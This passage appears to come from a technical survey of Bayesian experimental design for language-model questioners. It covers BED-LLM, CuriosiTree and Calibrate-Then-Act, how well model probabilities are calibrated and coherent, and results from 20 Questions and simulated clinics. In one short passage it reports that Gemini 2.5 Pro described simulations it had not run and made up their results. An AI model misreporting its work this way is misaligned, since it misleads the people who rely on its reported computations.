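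Choudhury and colleagues argue that neither shortcut is reasonable, because some ordinary questions have much clearer answers than others. If the target is a dog, the answer to "Is it an animal?" is almost certain, but "Does it have black fur?" could be answered either way. Omitting the second part of the estimator also saves no model calls, because both parts use the same answer probabilities.

### Two orders, two joint distributions

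A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of target and answer. A language model can produce two different joint distributions, depending on whether the program samples the target or the answer first, because the two orders require different prompts.

Suppose a model names an eagle 40% of the time when asked to guess an animal. If told that the animal is an eagle and asked "Can it fly?", it gives "yes" a probability of 95%. The combination of "eagle" and "yes" therefore has a probability of 38%. Now suppose the program first asks whether the animal can fly, without naming one, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 20%. Once told that the animal can fly, the model names an eagle 70% of the time. Calculated this way, the same combination has a probability of 14%.

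BED-LLM samples the target first, which Choudhury and colleagues call the prior–likelihood pairing. This order requires plausible examples of targets and accurate probabilities for the answers. The reverse order, which they call the data–estimation pairing, requires plausible examples of answers and accurate probabilities for the targets.

Language models can write plausible examples of long, complicated things, but it is much harder to measure their uncertainty over them. Choudhury and colleagues imagine a model that has to work out what Python program a user wants, where the program is the target and the answers are "yes" or "no" to questions about its behaviour. The model's probability of "yes" given a particular program can be a sensible measure of uncertainty, but its entropy over all possible programs is much less meaningful, partly because many differently written programs do the same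 thing. Rainforth concludes that good uncertainty estimates for the answers can be enough, without good estimates for the target.

Sampling the target first also lets the program correct its belief about the target before using it, by deleting contradictory hypotheses and encouraging variety. If the program sampled the answer first, that belief would be only implicit, and the program would have to recover it by averaging over imagined answers to the next question. The belief could then differ from one candidate question to another.

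Choudhury and colleagues would consider the reverse order if the answers were more complex than the target, as with the patient who describes a pain in their own words. The reverse order could also suit scientific work in which an external simulator predicts the data and the language model interprets them. It could also suit a system that updates its belief only by adding each answer to the prompt, because the reverse order scores questions by that same kind of update.

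The BED-LLM paper advises against mixing the two orders. For instance, a program could ask the model directly how likely a "yes" is, without naming a hypothesis, and use that probability in the first part of the estimator. The two parts would then come from different joint distributions, so their difference would no longer be an information gain and could even be negative. If the model directly gave "yes" a probability of 99% for the mammal question, the first part would be 0.08 bits and the supposed gain would be −0.06 bits.

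### The score and the update do not fully match

EIG is the average drop in entropy predicted if the questioner updated its belief with Bayes' rule. BED-LLM uses its filter instead because a full Bayesian update would take too many model calls. Choudhury and colleagues expect the filter to behave more like Bayes' rule than simply adding answers to the prompt would. The filter often removes a large share of the new samples, and it keeps older hypotheses until an answer contradicts them.

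The two updates can still differ considerably. If the answer to "Is it cute?" is "yes", Bayes' rule lowers the frog's probability from 0.33 to 0.19, but BED-LLM leaves it at 0.33 because "yes" had a probability above 0.2 for all three animals. The filter therefore cannot accumulate weak evidence. Suppose each of the last five answers had a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under another. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, Bayes' rule would favour the first by 243 to 1, while BED-LLM would still treat them as equally likely.

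When an answer's probability under a hypothesis falls below the threshold, BED-LLM deletes the hypothesis. The model may propose it again later, but the program checks new hypotheses against the whole conversation and will delete it again. This hard elimination has some tolerance for ambiguous answers, but if the answerer makes a mistake on a question where the model is confident of the opposite answer, BED-LLM can lose the target in the same way as Uncertainty of Thoughts.

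The filter comes closest to Bayes' rule when questions have clear answers. After a "yes" to the mammal question, BED-LLM keeps only the dog, and Bayes' rule gives the dog a probability of 0.96. EIG favours such questions, so choosing questions by EIG may partly compensate for the crude update.

### Results in 20 Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on three sets of 100 targets, called Animals, Celebrities and Things. OpenAI's o3 generated the animals, which range from the zebra to a sea slug called the blue dragon. The other two sets came from earlier research. Things includes professions, events and mythical creatures as well as objects. The questioner knew only the category, not the list of targets.

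The questioner and answerer were separate copies of the same model. After each answer, the researchers recorded the questioner's best guess but did not add it to the conversation. The program also used one of its 20 turns to name a target if only one hypothesis remained or if a direct guess had the highest score.

The final results cover GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which newer models have since replaced. BED-LLM had the highest success rate in all 18 combinations of model and target set. On average, it beat direct prompting by 40.4 percentage points (49.7 on Animals, 46.2 on Celebrities and 25.3 on Things).

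The next table gives success rates in percent. The last column is the plain average over the 18 combinations.

| Method | GPT-4o on Celebrities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 86 | 70.7 |
| Answer entropy only | 64 | 57.6 |
| Even split | 63 | 55.4 |
| Answer sampled before target | 55 | 42.2 |
| Chain of thought | 63 | 39.5 |
| Model chooses from the candidates | 50 | 38.6 |
| Direct prompting | 45 | 30.3 |
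| Unfiltered beliefs | 52 | 26.8 |

With 100 targets, each success rate has a standard error of up to 5 points. Some individual leads, such as Llama 3.3's 55% with BED-LLM against 46% with answer entropy on Celebrities, could therefore be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for BED-LLM coming first every time.

Choudhury and colleagues excluded Uncertainty of Thoughts from their tests because it requires an explicit list of possible targets, although Hu and colleagues had also tested an open-set version. The even-split method and the version that samples the answer first resemble parts of Uncertainty of Thoughts, but neither reproduces its simulated conversations.

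### What each comparison isolates

Four of the alternatives are ablations, which change one part of BED-LLM and leave the others in place.

The **answer-entropy-only** version omits the second part of the estimator but keeps the same prompts, hypotheses and filter. Its average success rate is 13.1 points lower than the full estimator's because it chooses some questions whose answers are uncertain for reasons unrelated to the target. The drop is largest on Celebrities, at 19.7 points.

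Sampling the answer before the target, instead of after it, lowers performance by 28.5 points on average. It also does worse than using answer entropy alone, even though it involves calculating a full information gain. That result supports Choudhury and colleagues' choice to measure uncertainty over short answers.

In the unfiltered-beliefs ablation, the program takes hypotheses from the model without checking them against earlier answers. The average falls by 43.9 points, the largest drop of any ablation. This version did worse than direct prompting in 11 of the 18 combinations, so using a correct formula can be worse than using none if the hypotheses contradict earlier answers.

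When the program still produces the hypotheses and candidate questions but the model picks the question that looks most informative, BED-LLM's average falls by 32.2 points, so good candidates alone do not explain its success. In Uncertainty of Thoughts, replacing the calculated reward with GPT-4's judgement lowered the score in 20 Questions by only 5.9 points. This drop may be smaller partly because the prompts in Uncertainty of Thoughts already require nearly even splits, which leaves the model fewer bad questions to choose.

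Unlike BED-LLM, the even-split baseline both assumes deterministic answers and ignores the uncertainty that remains once the target is known. It averages 55.4%, close to the 57.6% for answer entropy alone, so replacing fixed answers with probabilities brings little benefit by itself. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the probabilities help mainly because they let the method subtract the uncertainty that does not come from the target.

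BED-LLM and the answer-entropy version have similar success rates early in the game, but BED-LLM does better after roughly seven to ten questions. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that good questions may take time to have an effect, or that accurate scoring matters more when few hypotheses remain and useful questions are harder to find. When they extended the games to 50 questions with Qwen2.5-72B, the gap narrowed as the other methods eventually solved the easier games, but BED-LLM stayed ahead throughout.

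### When the answerer is a different model

Using the same model as questioner and answerer gives the questioner an unrealistic advantage, because it predicts answers with the model that will give them. A person may answer quite differently. Choudhury and colleagues therefore repeated the 20 Questions test with different models in the two roles.

BED-LLM still had a higher success rate than direct prompting and the answer-entropy version on every target set. The answer-entropy version lost much more of its advantage over direct prompting than BED-LLM did, and often did no better than direct prompting. This may be because it tends to choose questions with ambiguous answers, on which two models are most likely to disagree. When they disagree, the filter can delete the target.

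Having a different language model answer the questions can't fully represent having a person answer them. Two models trained on similar text may share assumptions, such as whether a penguin is cute, and neither is likely to misunderstand a simple question the way a tired or distracted person might.

The gains also depend on which model runs the method. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, reimplemented BED-LLM and found that with Qwen2.5-14B it did worse than the unaided model on animals. Kriz and colleagues found only modest gains over one small model's reasoning mode and suggest that the model's probabilities may be what limits the gains. Small size alone does not explain these results, since Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model Choudhury and colleagues used, improved from 8% to 63% on Animals.

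### Learning someone's taste in films

Most sensible questions in 20 Questions have a clear answer once the target is known, but questions about taste often don't, so Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether BED-LLM could learn what films a person enjoys. They had o3 write a paragraph about the taste of each of 200 real users, based on their ratings in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The answerer then played a person with one of these profiles.

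Each hypothesis in this test is also a paragraph, in this case a profile of a person's taste in films. Rainforth shows one describing someone who enjoys fast thrillers with clever twists but dislikes predictable plots and subtitles. The program aims for at least five profiles and compares eight candidate questions, each with four specific answers and "none of the above". With exactly five equally likely profiles, no question can have an expected information gain above log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, however much there is to learn about the person's taste.

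The questioner asked five questions and recommended ten films after each answer. The answerer rated each film from 1 to 5 on how well it fit the hidden profile. Choudhury and colleagues compared BED-LLM with direct prompting and with answer entropy alone. They could not use the version that samples the answer first, because that version would have to measure entropy over whole paragraphs of varying length.

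BED-LLM's recommendations had the highest average ratings by the third question with every model tested, but its lead was smaller than in 20 Questions. Choosing questions by answer entropy did about as well as direct prompting on average. This fits the argument against answer entropy, since the answers to preference questions are often uncertain but reveal little about the whole profile.

BED-LLM also stayed ahead when the questioner and answerer were different models. This time, direct prompting did clearly worse when Qwen2.5-72B asked the questions and GPT-4o-mini answered. In all these tests, a language model rated films against a written profile. The ratings therefore measure how well each method recovered the profile, not whether the 200 people behind the original ratings would have enjoyed the films.

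## How does CuriosiTree weigh information against the price of getting it?

Uncertainty of Thoughts and BED-LLM only ask questions, and they treat every question as equally costly. A doctor can also think for longer, look something up or order a test, and these actions have different costs. In *The Curious Language Model*, Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025) designed CuriosiTree to choose among all of these actions by subtracting a cost penalty from each one's expected information gain (EIG). Like Uncertainty of Thoughts, it works with models whose next-word probabilities are unavailable.

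### One turn of the method

At the start of each turn, the program prompts the model for the k most probable diagnoses and a probability score for each, then divides the scores by their sum so that they add up to 1. If the highest score reaches a threshold τ, the program gives that diagnosis and stops. Otherwise the model drafts several actions of each kind, and the program discards any that the remaining budget cannot cover. From the rest it picks the action a with the highest value of

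EIG(a) − λ c(a),

where c(a) is the cost of the action and λ sets how much information one unit of cost is worth. With λ = 0.1, an action has to bring an extra 0.1 bits to justify each extra unit of cost. The program adds the real result to the conversation and starts the next turn with a new list of diagnoses. If the budget runs out before any diagnosis reaches the threshold, the program abstains.

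Cooper and colleagues describe this as a greedy tree search, but the tree is only one step deep. The program simulates the possible results of each action and scores them, but doesn't simulate what it would do next. A question's score therefore leaves out how much the answer would help in choosing which test to order.

### Simulating an answer for each diagnosis

To score a question or a test, the program needs an estimate of the possible results. It could prompt the model to play the patient many times without naming a disease. In theory, the replies would reflect each disease in proportion to its probability, but Cooper and colleagues found that they varied much less than this. If nearly every simulated patient reports tiredness and aching joints, the estimate leaves out what patients with the other diseases would say.

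CuriosiTree's solution, called prior locking, is to name each of the k diagnoses in turn, simulate a result for a patient with that disease, and average the k simulations with equal weight. BED-LLM also starts from the hypothesis and then considers the answer. However, it reads the probabilities of short answers directly, while CuriosiTree samples answers of any length.

The program could then have the model write a new list of diagnoses after each simulated answer and measure its entropy. Cooper and colleagues decided against this because such a list covers only k diagnoses and may spread probability over several names for nearly the same disease. Instead, the model judges which of the current k diagnoses are still logically consistent with the answer. If m of them survive, the answer scores

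−log₂(m/k).

An answer that leaves half of the diagnoses scores 1 bit, and one that leaves all of them scores 0. The program also gives 0 if no diagnoses remain.

### When the average score equals EIG

Suppose the k hypotheses are equally likely and each one fixes the answer. The possible answers then sort the hypotheses into groups, with n_y hypotheses in the group that produces answer y. If the target is in that group, the answer leaves n_y hypotheses and scores −log₂(n_y/k). This happens in n_y of the k simulations, so the average score is

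Σ (n_y/k) × [−log₂(n_y/k)].

The fraction n_y/k is also the probability of answer y, so this sum is the entropy of the answer, which equals the EIG when answers are deterministic. This holds for any number of possible answers. For example, a test with three possible results that splits eight diseases into groups of 4, 2 and 2 has an average score of 1.5 bits.

The paper's pseudocode shows only one logarithm per action, so it is unclear whether the program averages the scores, as here, or averages the surviving fractions before taking the logarithm. For a question that separates one disease from three others, averaging the fractions would give 0.68 bits instead of the correct 0.81.

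The score stops matching EIG when some hypotheses are more likely than others. Suppose the model gives one disease a probability of 85% and three others 5% each. A question that splits the four diseases into two pairs scores 1 bit, but its EIG is 0.47 bits. A question that separates the most likely disease from the rest scores 0.81 bits, and its EIG is 0.61 bits. The program would therefore choose the wrong question. The algorithm uses the model's confidence scores only to decide which diagnoses make the list and when to stop. Its formula for choosing an action still counts all k diagnoses equally, although Cooper and colleagues present the confidence scores as a way to relax Uncertainty of Thoughts' assumption of equal probabilities.

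The score is also wrong when an answer shifts the odds without ruling anything out. If a symptom occurs in 90% of patients with one disease and 30% with another, and the two diseases are equally likely, asking about it has an EIG of 0.30 bits. But the question scores zero because either answer is logically consistent with both diseases. The same rule correctly gives irrelevant questions low scores, since their answers rule nothing out. When Cooper and colleagues compared four questions, "What is the best brand of BBQ for an outdoor family event?" got a low score and "What brings you into the clinic today?" a high one, as they had predicted.

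The true disease may also be missing from the list, in which case no simulated answer comes from it. A question about recent travel might point to malaria, but it scores zero if its answer fits every disease on the list. An answer that ruled out every disease on the list would also score zero, even though it would be very informative. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a missing diagnosis can bias the score, but they found the score effective in practice. The next turn's list may include the missing disease, if the program has not already stopped. Dividing the scores by their sum makes stopping early more likely. If the model gives five diseases 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, half of the probability belongs to diseases not on the list, but the division raises the first score from 0.30 to 0.60.

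### A choice among four actions

In their experiments, Cooper and colleagues charged 1 unit for a reasoning step, 1 for a Wikipedia search, 2 for a question to the patient and 3 for a lab test, and set λ to 0.1. Suppose eight diseases are equally likely and the program compares one action of each kind. The scores and charges below are in bits.

| Action | Effect on the eight diseases | Score | Charge | Result |
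|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason further | Rules out one | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Search Wikipedia | Rules out two | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Ask the patient | Splits them 5/3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Order a test | Splits them 4/4 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The test is slightly more informative, but the program asks the question because it is cheaper. It does so only because the two scores are so close. If the question split the diseases 6/2, its score would be 0.81 bits and the program would order the test.

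Cost can change a decision only when two scores differ by less than their charges do. The charges never differ by more than 0.2 bits, and those for a question and a test differ by 0.1. If the list had five equally likely diseases, a yes-or-no question or test could score only 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits, so cost would only break ties between a question and a test. Ties may be common with so few possible scores, but a charge this small will seldom keep the program from ordering an expensive test. Cooper and colleagues' baselines did not include a version with λ set to zero, so their results do not show how much the charge contributed.

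The paper describes the costs as "largely arbitrary", though their order roughly follows clinical practice. All laboratory tests cost the same. In one sample run, the program asked a patient with a weak arm one opening question, then ordered a blood test and a muscle biopsy for 3 units each, although a real clinic would be unlikely to price the two equally.

Besides its low price, reasoning has an advantage in how it is scored. The program only simulates answers to questions and tests, but it writes out each candidate thought in full and scores it by what it rules out. A thought that rules out four of five diseases scores 2.32 bits even if its argument is unsound, while a yes-or-no question about the same diseases can average at most 0.97. The program also has no option to stop when no action is worth its price. If every action scores zero bits, it chooses another thought or search, because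 the price of these is only 0.1.

### The simulated clinic

Cooper and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 70B, which played both the clinician and the patient. They gave the patient model the disease and told it to answer tersely, without using medical vocabulary or naming the disease. It also made up plausible laboratory results. The clinician model started with no information and considered five candidate actions of each kind, or 20 in total, on each turn. They ran each method 50 times on each of ten diseases.

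The experiments compared CuriosiTree with four versions that were each restricted to a single kind of action, and with two that could use all four kinds. One picked a candidate action at random. In the other, called self-evaluation, the model rated how informative each candidate was relative to its cost.

Three measures describe the outcomes. Coverage is the share of runs in which the method gave a diagnosis instead of abstaining, selective success is the share of those diagnoses that were correct, and total success is the share of all runs that ended in a correct diagnosis. For example, a method that diagnoses 40 of 50 patients, 30 of them correctly, has 80% coverage, 75% selective success and 60% total success. An abstention therefore lowers total success as much as a wrong diagnosis does, although in a real clinic a wrong diagnosis could do more harm.

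On lupus, the disease the main paper discusses, Cooper and colleagues report that CuriosiTree had significantly higher total success and coverage than the baselines, at lower cost. They do not claim the same for selective success, so at least part of the advantage came from reaching the confidence threshold more often within the budget.

The versions that could only reason or only search Wikipedia never found the correct diagnosis, which was almost inevitable because neither could learn anything about the patient. The version that could only question the patient did much better, and compared favourably with both random choice and self-evaluation. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to unusually descriptive replies from the simulated patient, who tended to report textbook symptoms such as a butterfly-shaped rash across the cheeks. CuriosiTree chose questions more often than any other action,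 whereas self-evaluation mostly chose reasoning, so part of CuriosiTree's advantage may come from asking a very helpful patient more questions.

### The nine other diagnoses

The supplement plots costs and actions for the other nine diseases, but it gives no combined result or written conclusion about whether CuriosiTree's lead holds for them. The paper bases its argument for that lead on 50 runs per method with one disease. With 50 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

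The supplement also contains one CuriosiTree run for each of the nine. Cooper and colleagues deliberately included both successes and failures, so these runs illustrate how the method behaves but not how often it works.

| Disease | Outcome of the sample run |
|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Correct |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | Correct |
| Multiple sclerosis | Correct |
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | Correct |
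| Myasthenia gravis | Correct |
| Primary biliary cirrhosis | Wrong: primary sclerosing cholangitis |
| Asthma | Wrong: chronic obstructive pulmonary disease |
| Cystic fibrosis | Wrong: chronic obstructive pulmonary disease |
| Hypertension | Abstained |

The diabetes run used 5 units on one question and one blood glucose test. The hypertension run used 18 units on a urine test and questions about headaches, heat exhaustion and the food at a family reunion, but it did not include a blood pressure measurement.

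In the asthma run, the program ordered a lung function test and then searched Wikipedia for how to diagnose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. It retrieved a general description of that disease, which contained nothing about this patient, and then diagnosed the patient with it. The error in the primary biliary cirrhosis case may have started with the simulated laboratory, which reported beaded bile ducts, a classic sign of the disease the program wrongly diagnosed.

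### What the reasoning steps did

Cooper and colleagues examined 95 reasoning steps from the lupus runs, excluding final steps. The most probable diagnosis stayed the same in 84% of these steps, and entropy fell in 62%. They suggest that reasoning mainly increases the model's confidence in the diagnosis it already ranks highest.

That can help if the model has missed the significance of something the patient said. But a reasoning step adds no new observation, and a belief with lower entropy is not necessarily more accurate. In the sample lupus run, the program asked two questions and took three reasoning steps, two of which named lupus as a possibility, then searched Wikipedia and made the correct diagnosis. The same process could carry a wrong diagnosis past the threshold, and the 95 steps do not show how often this happened.

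### Letting the model reason about cost

CuriosiTree's confidence threshold for giving a diagnosis is the same whatever the next action costs. It would make more sense to continue at 90% confidence if a decisive test were nearly free, and to stop earlier if the test were very expensive. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) includes costs in the decision to stop. It gives the model estimated probabilities and the price of each action, then lets the model decide what to do. The goal is task success after costs rather than information gain, so an answer has value only if it improves the final decision.

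They first tried this on a version of Pandora's Box, a classic puzzle. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. The player can guess at any time or check a box first, but each check multiplies the eventual prize by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Ding and colleagues say the best policy is to guess once the most probable box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. Guessing is certainly right above γ, because a player who checks first can expect at most γ.

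With more than two boxes, however, checking is not always best when the most likely box has a probability below γ. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 and γ = 0.6, an immediate guess is worth 0.50. If the player checks the first box instead, half the time they find the prize and collect 0.6. The other half of the time, they can check one of the other two boxes and collect 0.36, so checking is worth 0.48 on average.

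In 100 games with three boxes, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, followed the researchers' optimal policy 94% of the time when it received the probabilities and could reason before acting. This fell to 23% without the probabilities, and to 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning. The comparison with 23% is a little unfair, because no player could follow the policy reliably without knowing the probabilities. The drop to 20% shows that the model also needed to reason about them.

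Outside such puzzles, someone has to estimate the probabilities. Ding and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer from memory or after a search, which reduced the reward to a fraction γ of its full value. Searching gives a higher expected reward if the chance of a correct answer after the search, multiplied by γ, exceeds the chance without it. If the model would be right 58% of the time after searching and γ is 0.5, it should search whenever its confidence in its answer from memory is below 29%.

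The model's confidence was far too inaccurate for this rule, so the researchers used questions with known answers to learn a correction. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. With the corrected estimates, the model searched less often when the penalty for searching was higher, but its average reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293. The correction requires labelled examples, which CuriosiTree does not need.

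In another experiment, a model had to read data files whose format was unknown. It could test one feature of the format, such as whether commas or tabs separated the columns, or run its code to see whether it worked. Each action carried a penalty. A small separate model estimated the format from the file name. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without these estimates always tested before running code, whatever the penalties. An agent trained with the estimates adapted to the penalties, and the average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. The improvement was statistically significant at the two settings where the penalty for running code was relatively small, but not at the two where it was large.

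Ding and colleagues describe the method as robust to imperfect estimates because the reward fell gradually as they made the estimates worse. But with noisy estimates, or with equal probabilities for every format, the reward was 0.251, below the 0.259 of the agent trained without estimates. When the estimates gave a wrong option 95% probability, the reward fell to 0.203.

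## How far can a model's own probabilities be trusted as beliefs?

Expected information gain (EIG) is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. If a model gives the right disease almost no chance, a question that would reveal that disease scores close to zero, even if the arithmetic is correct. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often hypotheses are true, so that those given 80% are right about eight times in ten. They are coherent if they fit together, for example by adding up to 1. A questioner who is always 99% sure the animal is a dog, and spreads the other 1% over the remaining animals, is coherent but badly calibrated if the answerer picks animals at random.

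### Where the numbers come from

BED-LLM reads the model's next-word probabilities, which give a number for every possible answer at once. Arnould and colleagues avoid this method because many chat models either hide these probabilities or put nearly all the weight on one word. Such extreme probabilities distort EIG. If the model gives 99.9% to one answer for every pair of question and hypothesis, even "Is it cute?" seems to have a definite answer, and the program can no longer tell ambiguous questions from clear ones.

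A program can instead prompt the model to write out a probability, as CuriosiTree does for its diagnoses. Written probabilities can cluster at the extremes too. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a repeat of a psychology experiment on how people update beliefs, in which 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio means the model gave the evidence some chance under one hypothesis and none under the other. If a single answer provides that evidence, Bayes' rule reduces the second hypothesis's probability to zero.

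In repeated sampling, the program asks the model for a guess many times and counts the results, so the model never has to state a probability. But the same few guesses keep recurring, like the painters in the van Gogh example. Choudhury and colleagues found that this overconfidence persisted despite careful prompting and a high temperature, and grew worse as the conversation went on. Sampling also misses hypotheses. One with a true probability of 1% will be absent from 20 independent samples about 82% of the time, and the program will then treat it as impossible.

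Giving every hypothesis equal weight removes the advantage of those the model favours, but it makes a rare tropical disease as likely as a cold and gives no probability to a hypothesis missing from the list.

### Coherence across prompts and wordings

A standard test of coherence is the Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by someone's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 50% to no rain should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets that together return $1. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' answers to related forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they found Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of error. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini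 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

This matters for BED-LLM, which gives the model one hypothesis at a time. The program can make the probabilities in the final belief add up to 1, but it can't make the model's separate answers consistent with each other.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, which BED-LLM relies on when it averages the probability of "yes" over the hypotheses:

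P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z).

In one type of test item, the prompt gave the model a news source's record of correct and incorrect reports. In separate prompts, the model estimated how likely a new claim was, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim would be if the source were careful or careless. The direct estimate for the claim should equal the one calculated from the other estimates. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average gap equivalent to about 9 points for a probability near 50%. The gaps were close to zero for most calculations where the prompt supplied every number, and larger where the model had to interpret words such as "usually" or link several claims together.

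Potash also asked some items in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's persisted. Averaging over several wordings would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors against the true probability, so a program could use the gap as a warning sign even when it can't check the answer.

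### The martingale test

Coherence also requires that the average of the possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, equal the current belief. Suppose four animals remain, the questioner gives the dog a probability of 25%, and the answerer errs one time in ten. The answer to "Does it bark?" will be "yes" 30% of the time, which raises the dog's probability to 75%, and "no" 70% of the time, which lowers it to 3.6%. The weighted average of these two probabilities is 25%.

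A questioner's possible beliefs after an answer, weighted by the probability of each answer, should average out to its present belief. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If the questioner could tell in advance that its probability for "dog" would rise on average, it should have raised it already. This property is why expected information gain (EIG) can't be negative. A mixture of several beliefs is at least as uncertain as those beliefs are on average, and the present belief is such a mixture, so an answer can't raise entropy on average. Having this property doesn't make a belief accurate, since a belief that never changes also has it.

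Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the property by having models continue a series of data, such as 50 coin flips. The flips a model generates contain no new information about the coin, so its average prediction for a later flip should equal its prediction for the next one.

When the models generated 25 flips, most results stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 flips, violations became more frequent. The researchers also found violations with numbers drawn from a bell curve and with short texts recording patients' symptoms and diseases. They use the term "introspective hallucinations" for cases where a model changes its prediction after reading its own output. They concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. This is a problem for any method that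 updates beliefs only by adding answers to the prompt, although the data were artificial and all the models are now old.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. In their example, the model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift. The researchers acknowledge that settling is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

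### Entrenchment and overreaction

A failed martingale test can reveal the direction of the error. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fitted a line relating each change in belief to the belief before it:

Δb = β₁b + β₀.

For a Bayesian reasoner, the slope β₁ should be zero. A positive slope means that beliefs that start high tend to rise further, which the researchers call entrenchment. They had six models reason step by step about future events, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper, while a second model rated how strongly each step supported a conclusion. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. In forecasting, steeper slopes were associated with less accurate predictions. CuriosiTree's reasoning steps may have the same fault, since they usually kept the leading diagnosis and increased the model's confidence.

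Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite error, overreaction to new data. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments on proteins, chemical reactions and materials, and received the results of each batch before choosing the next. A judge model estimated their beliefs from their written reasoning. The models overreacted on every dataset in the belief analysis, even when the researchers removed all chemical names from the prompt. Their beliefs changed about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones.

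These results are compatible because He and colleagues studied reasoning without new evidence, while Akke and colleagues studied the response to new evidence. A model could well become more confident in an opinion as it reasons, then abandon it too readily when given new data.

Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the test. If the judge happens to rate a belief too high at one step, the next rating will probably be lower, which looks like overreaction even if the belief never changed. In a simulation, the usual calculation gave a perfectly rational agent a slope of −0.035. The corrected calculation compares each change with the belief measured one step earlier, because the error in that measurement doesn't affect the change. It gave a slope of 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. This kind of noise pushes the slope down, so it can't explain the positive slopes He and colleagues found.

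### Updates with and without reasoning

A conversation requires many belief updates in a row, and errors can accumulate. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in strategic games, models' belief changes agreed less with Bayes' rule as the interaction went on.

Filbry and colleagues tested how models update their beliefs in 20 Questions. After each answer, they compared the model's belief with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own likelihoods. When five models answered without reasoning, their beliefs soon diverged from the Bayesian ones. They also gave the true animal over 30 percentage points less probability than a separate questioner that followed Bayes' rule. The three models that could reason did much better with reasoning turned on, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

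The researchers also invented a protein-classification task in which the prompt supplied every probability needed. Reasoning models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro described simulations it had not run and made up the results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian reference.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that reasoning models may no longer need BED-LLM's strict rules for updating beliefs, although they still recommend keeping an explicit record of the belief. Their 20 Questions result shows that a model can apply its own likelihoods consistently, but this is of limited use if those likelihoods are wrong. Potash found no link between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence, although all seven models tested did some reasoning.

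### Measuring uncertainty by the size of a set

Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, replace entropy with a measure that doesn't assume the model's probabilities are accurate. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns scores into a set of plausible answers. The program keeps every hypothesis whose score exceeds a threshold. It picks the threshold using examples with known targets, so that the set contains the true target at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

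Suppose a model always gives its top guess among seven animals a probability of 97% and the other six 0.5% each, but the top guess is right only 60% of the time. The entropy of this belief is 0.27 bits, which suggests that little uncertainty remains. But the threshold has to fall below 0.5% for the set of animals above it to include the true one 90% of the time. That set contains all seven animals, and its size corresponds to log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits.

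The program estimates the average size of the set after each candidate question and asks the question with the smallest estimate. This is a reasonable substitute for choosing by EIG because the expected log size of a properly calibrated set, with some adjustments, gives an upper bound on the remaining entropy. Strictly, the bound requires a threshold calibrated for the exact conversation so far, but there are far too many possible conversations to calibrate one for each. Chan and colleagues instead set one threshold for each number of questions asked, using randomly chosen or simulated conversations. The guarantee therefore holds on average over those conversations, which may differ from the ones the method produces.

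In a version of 20 Questions with 20 animals and Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy computed from the model's probabilities stayed roughly level throughout the game, but the measure based on set size fell as answers came in. The next table compares the methods over five runs.

| Method | Form of answer | Success rate (%) | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | Yes or no | 57 | 13.6 |
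| Entropy | Yes or no | 31 | 11.4 |
| Set size | Yes or no | 37 | 11.9 |
| Entropy | Free text | 65 | 10.0 |
| Set size | Free text | 83 | 10.6 |

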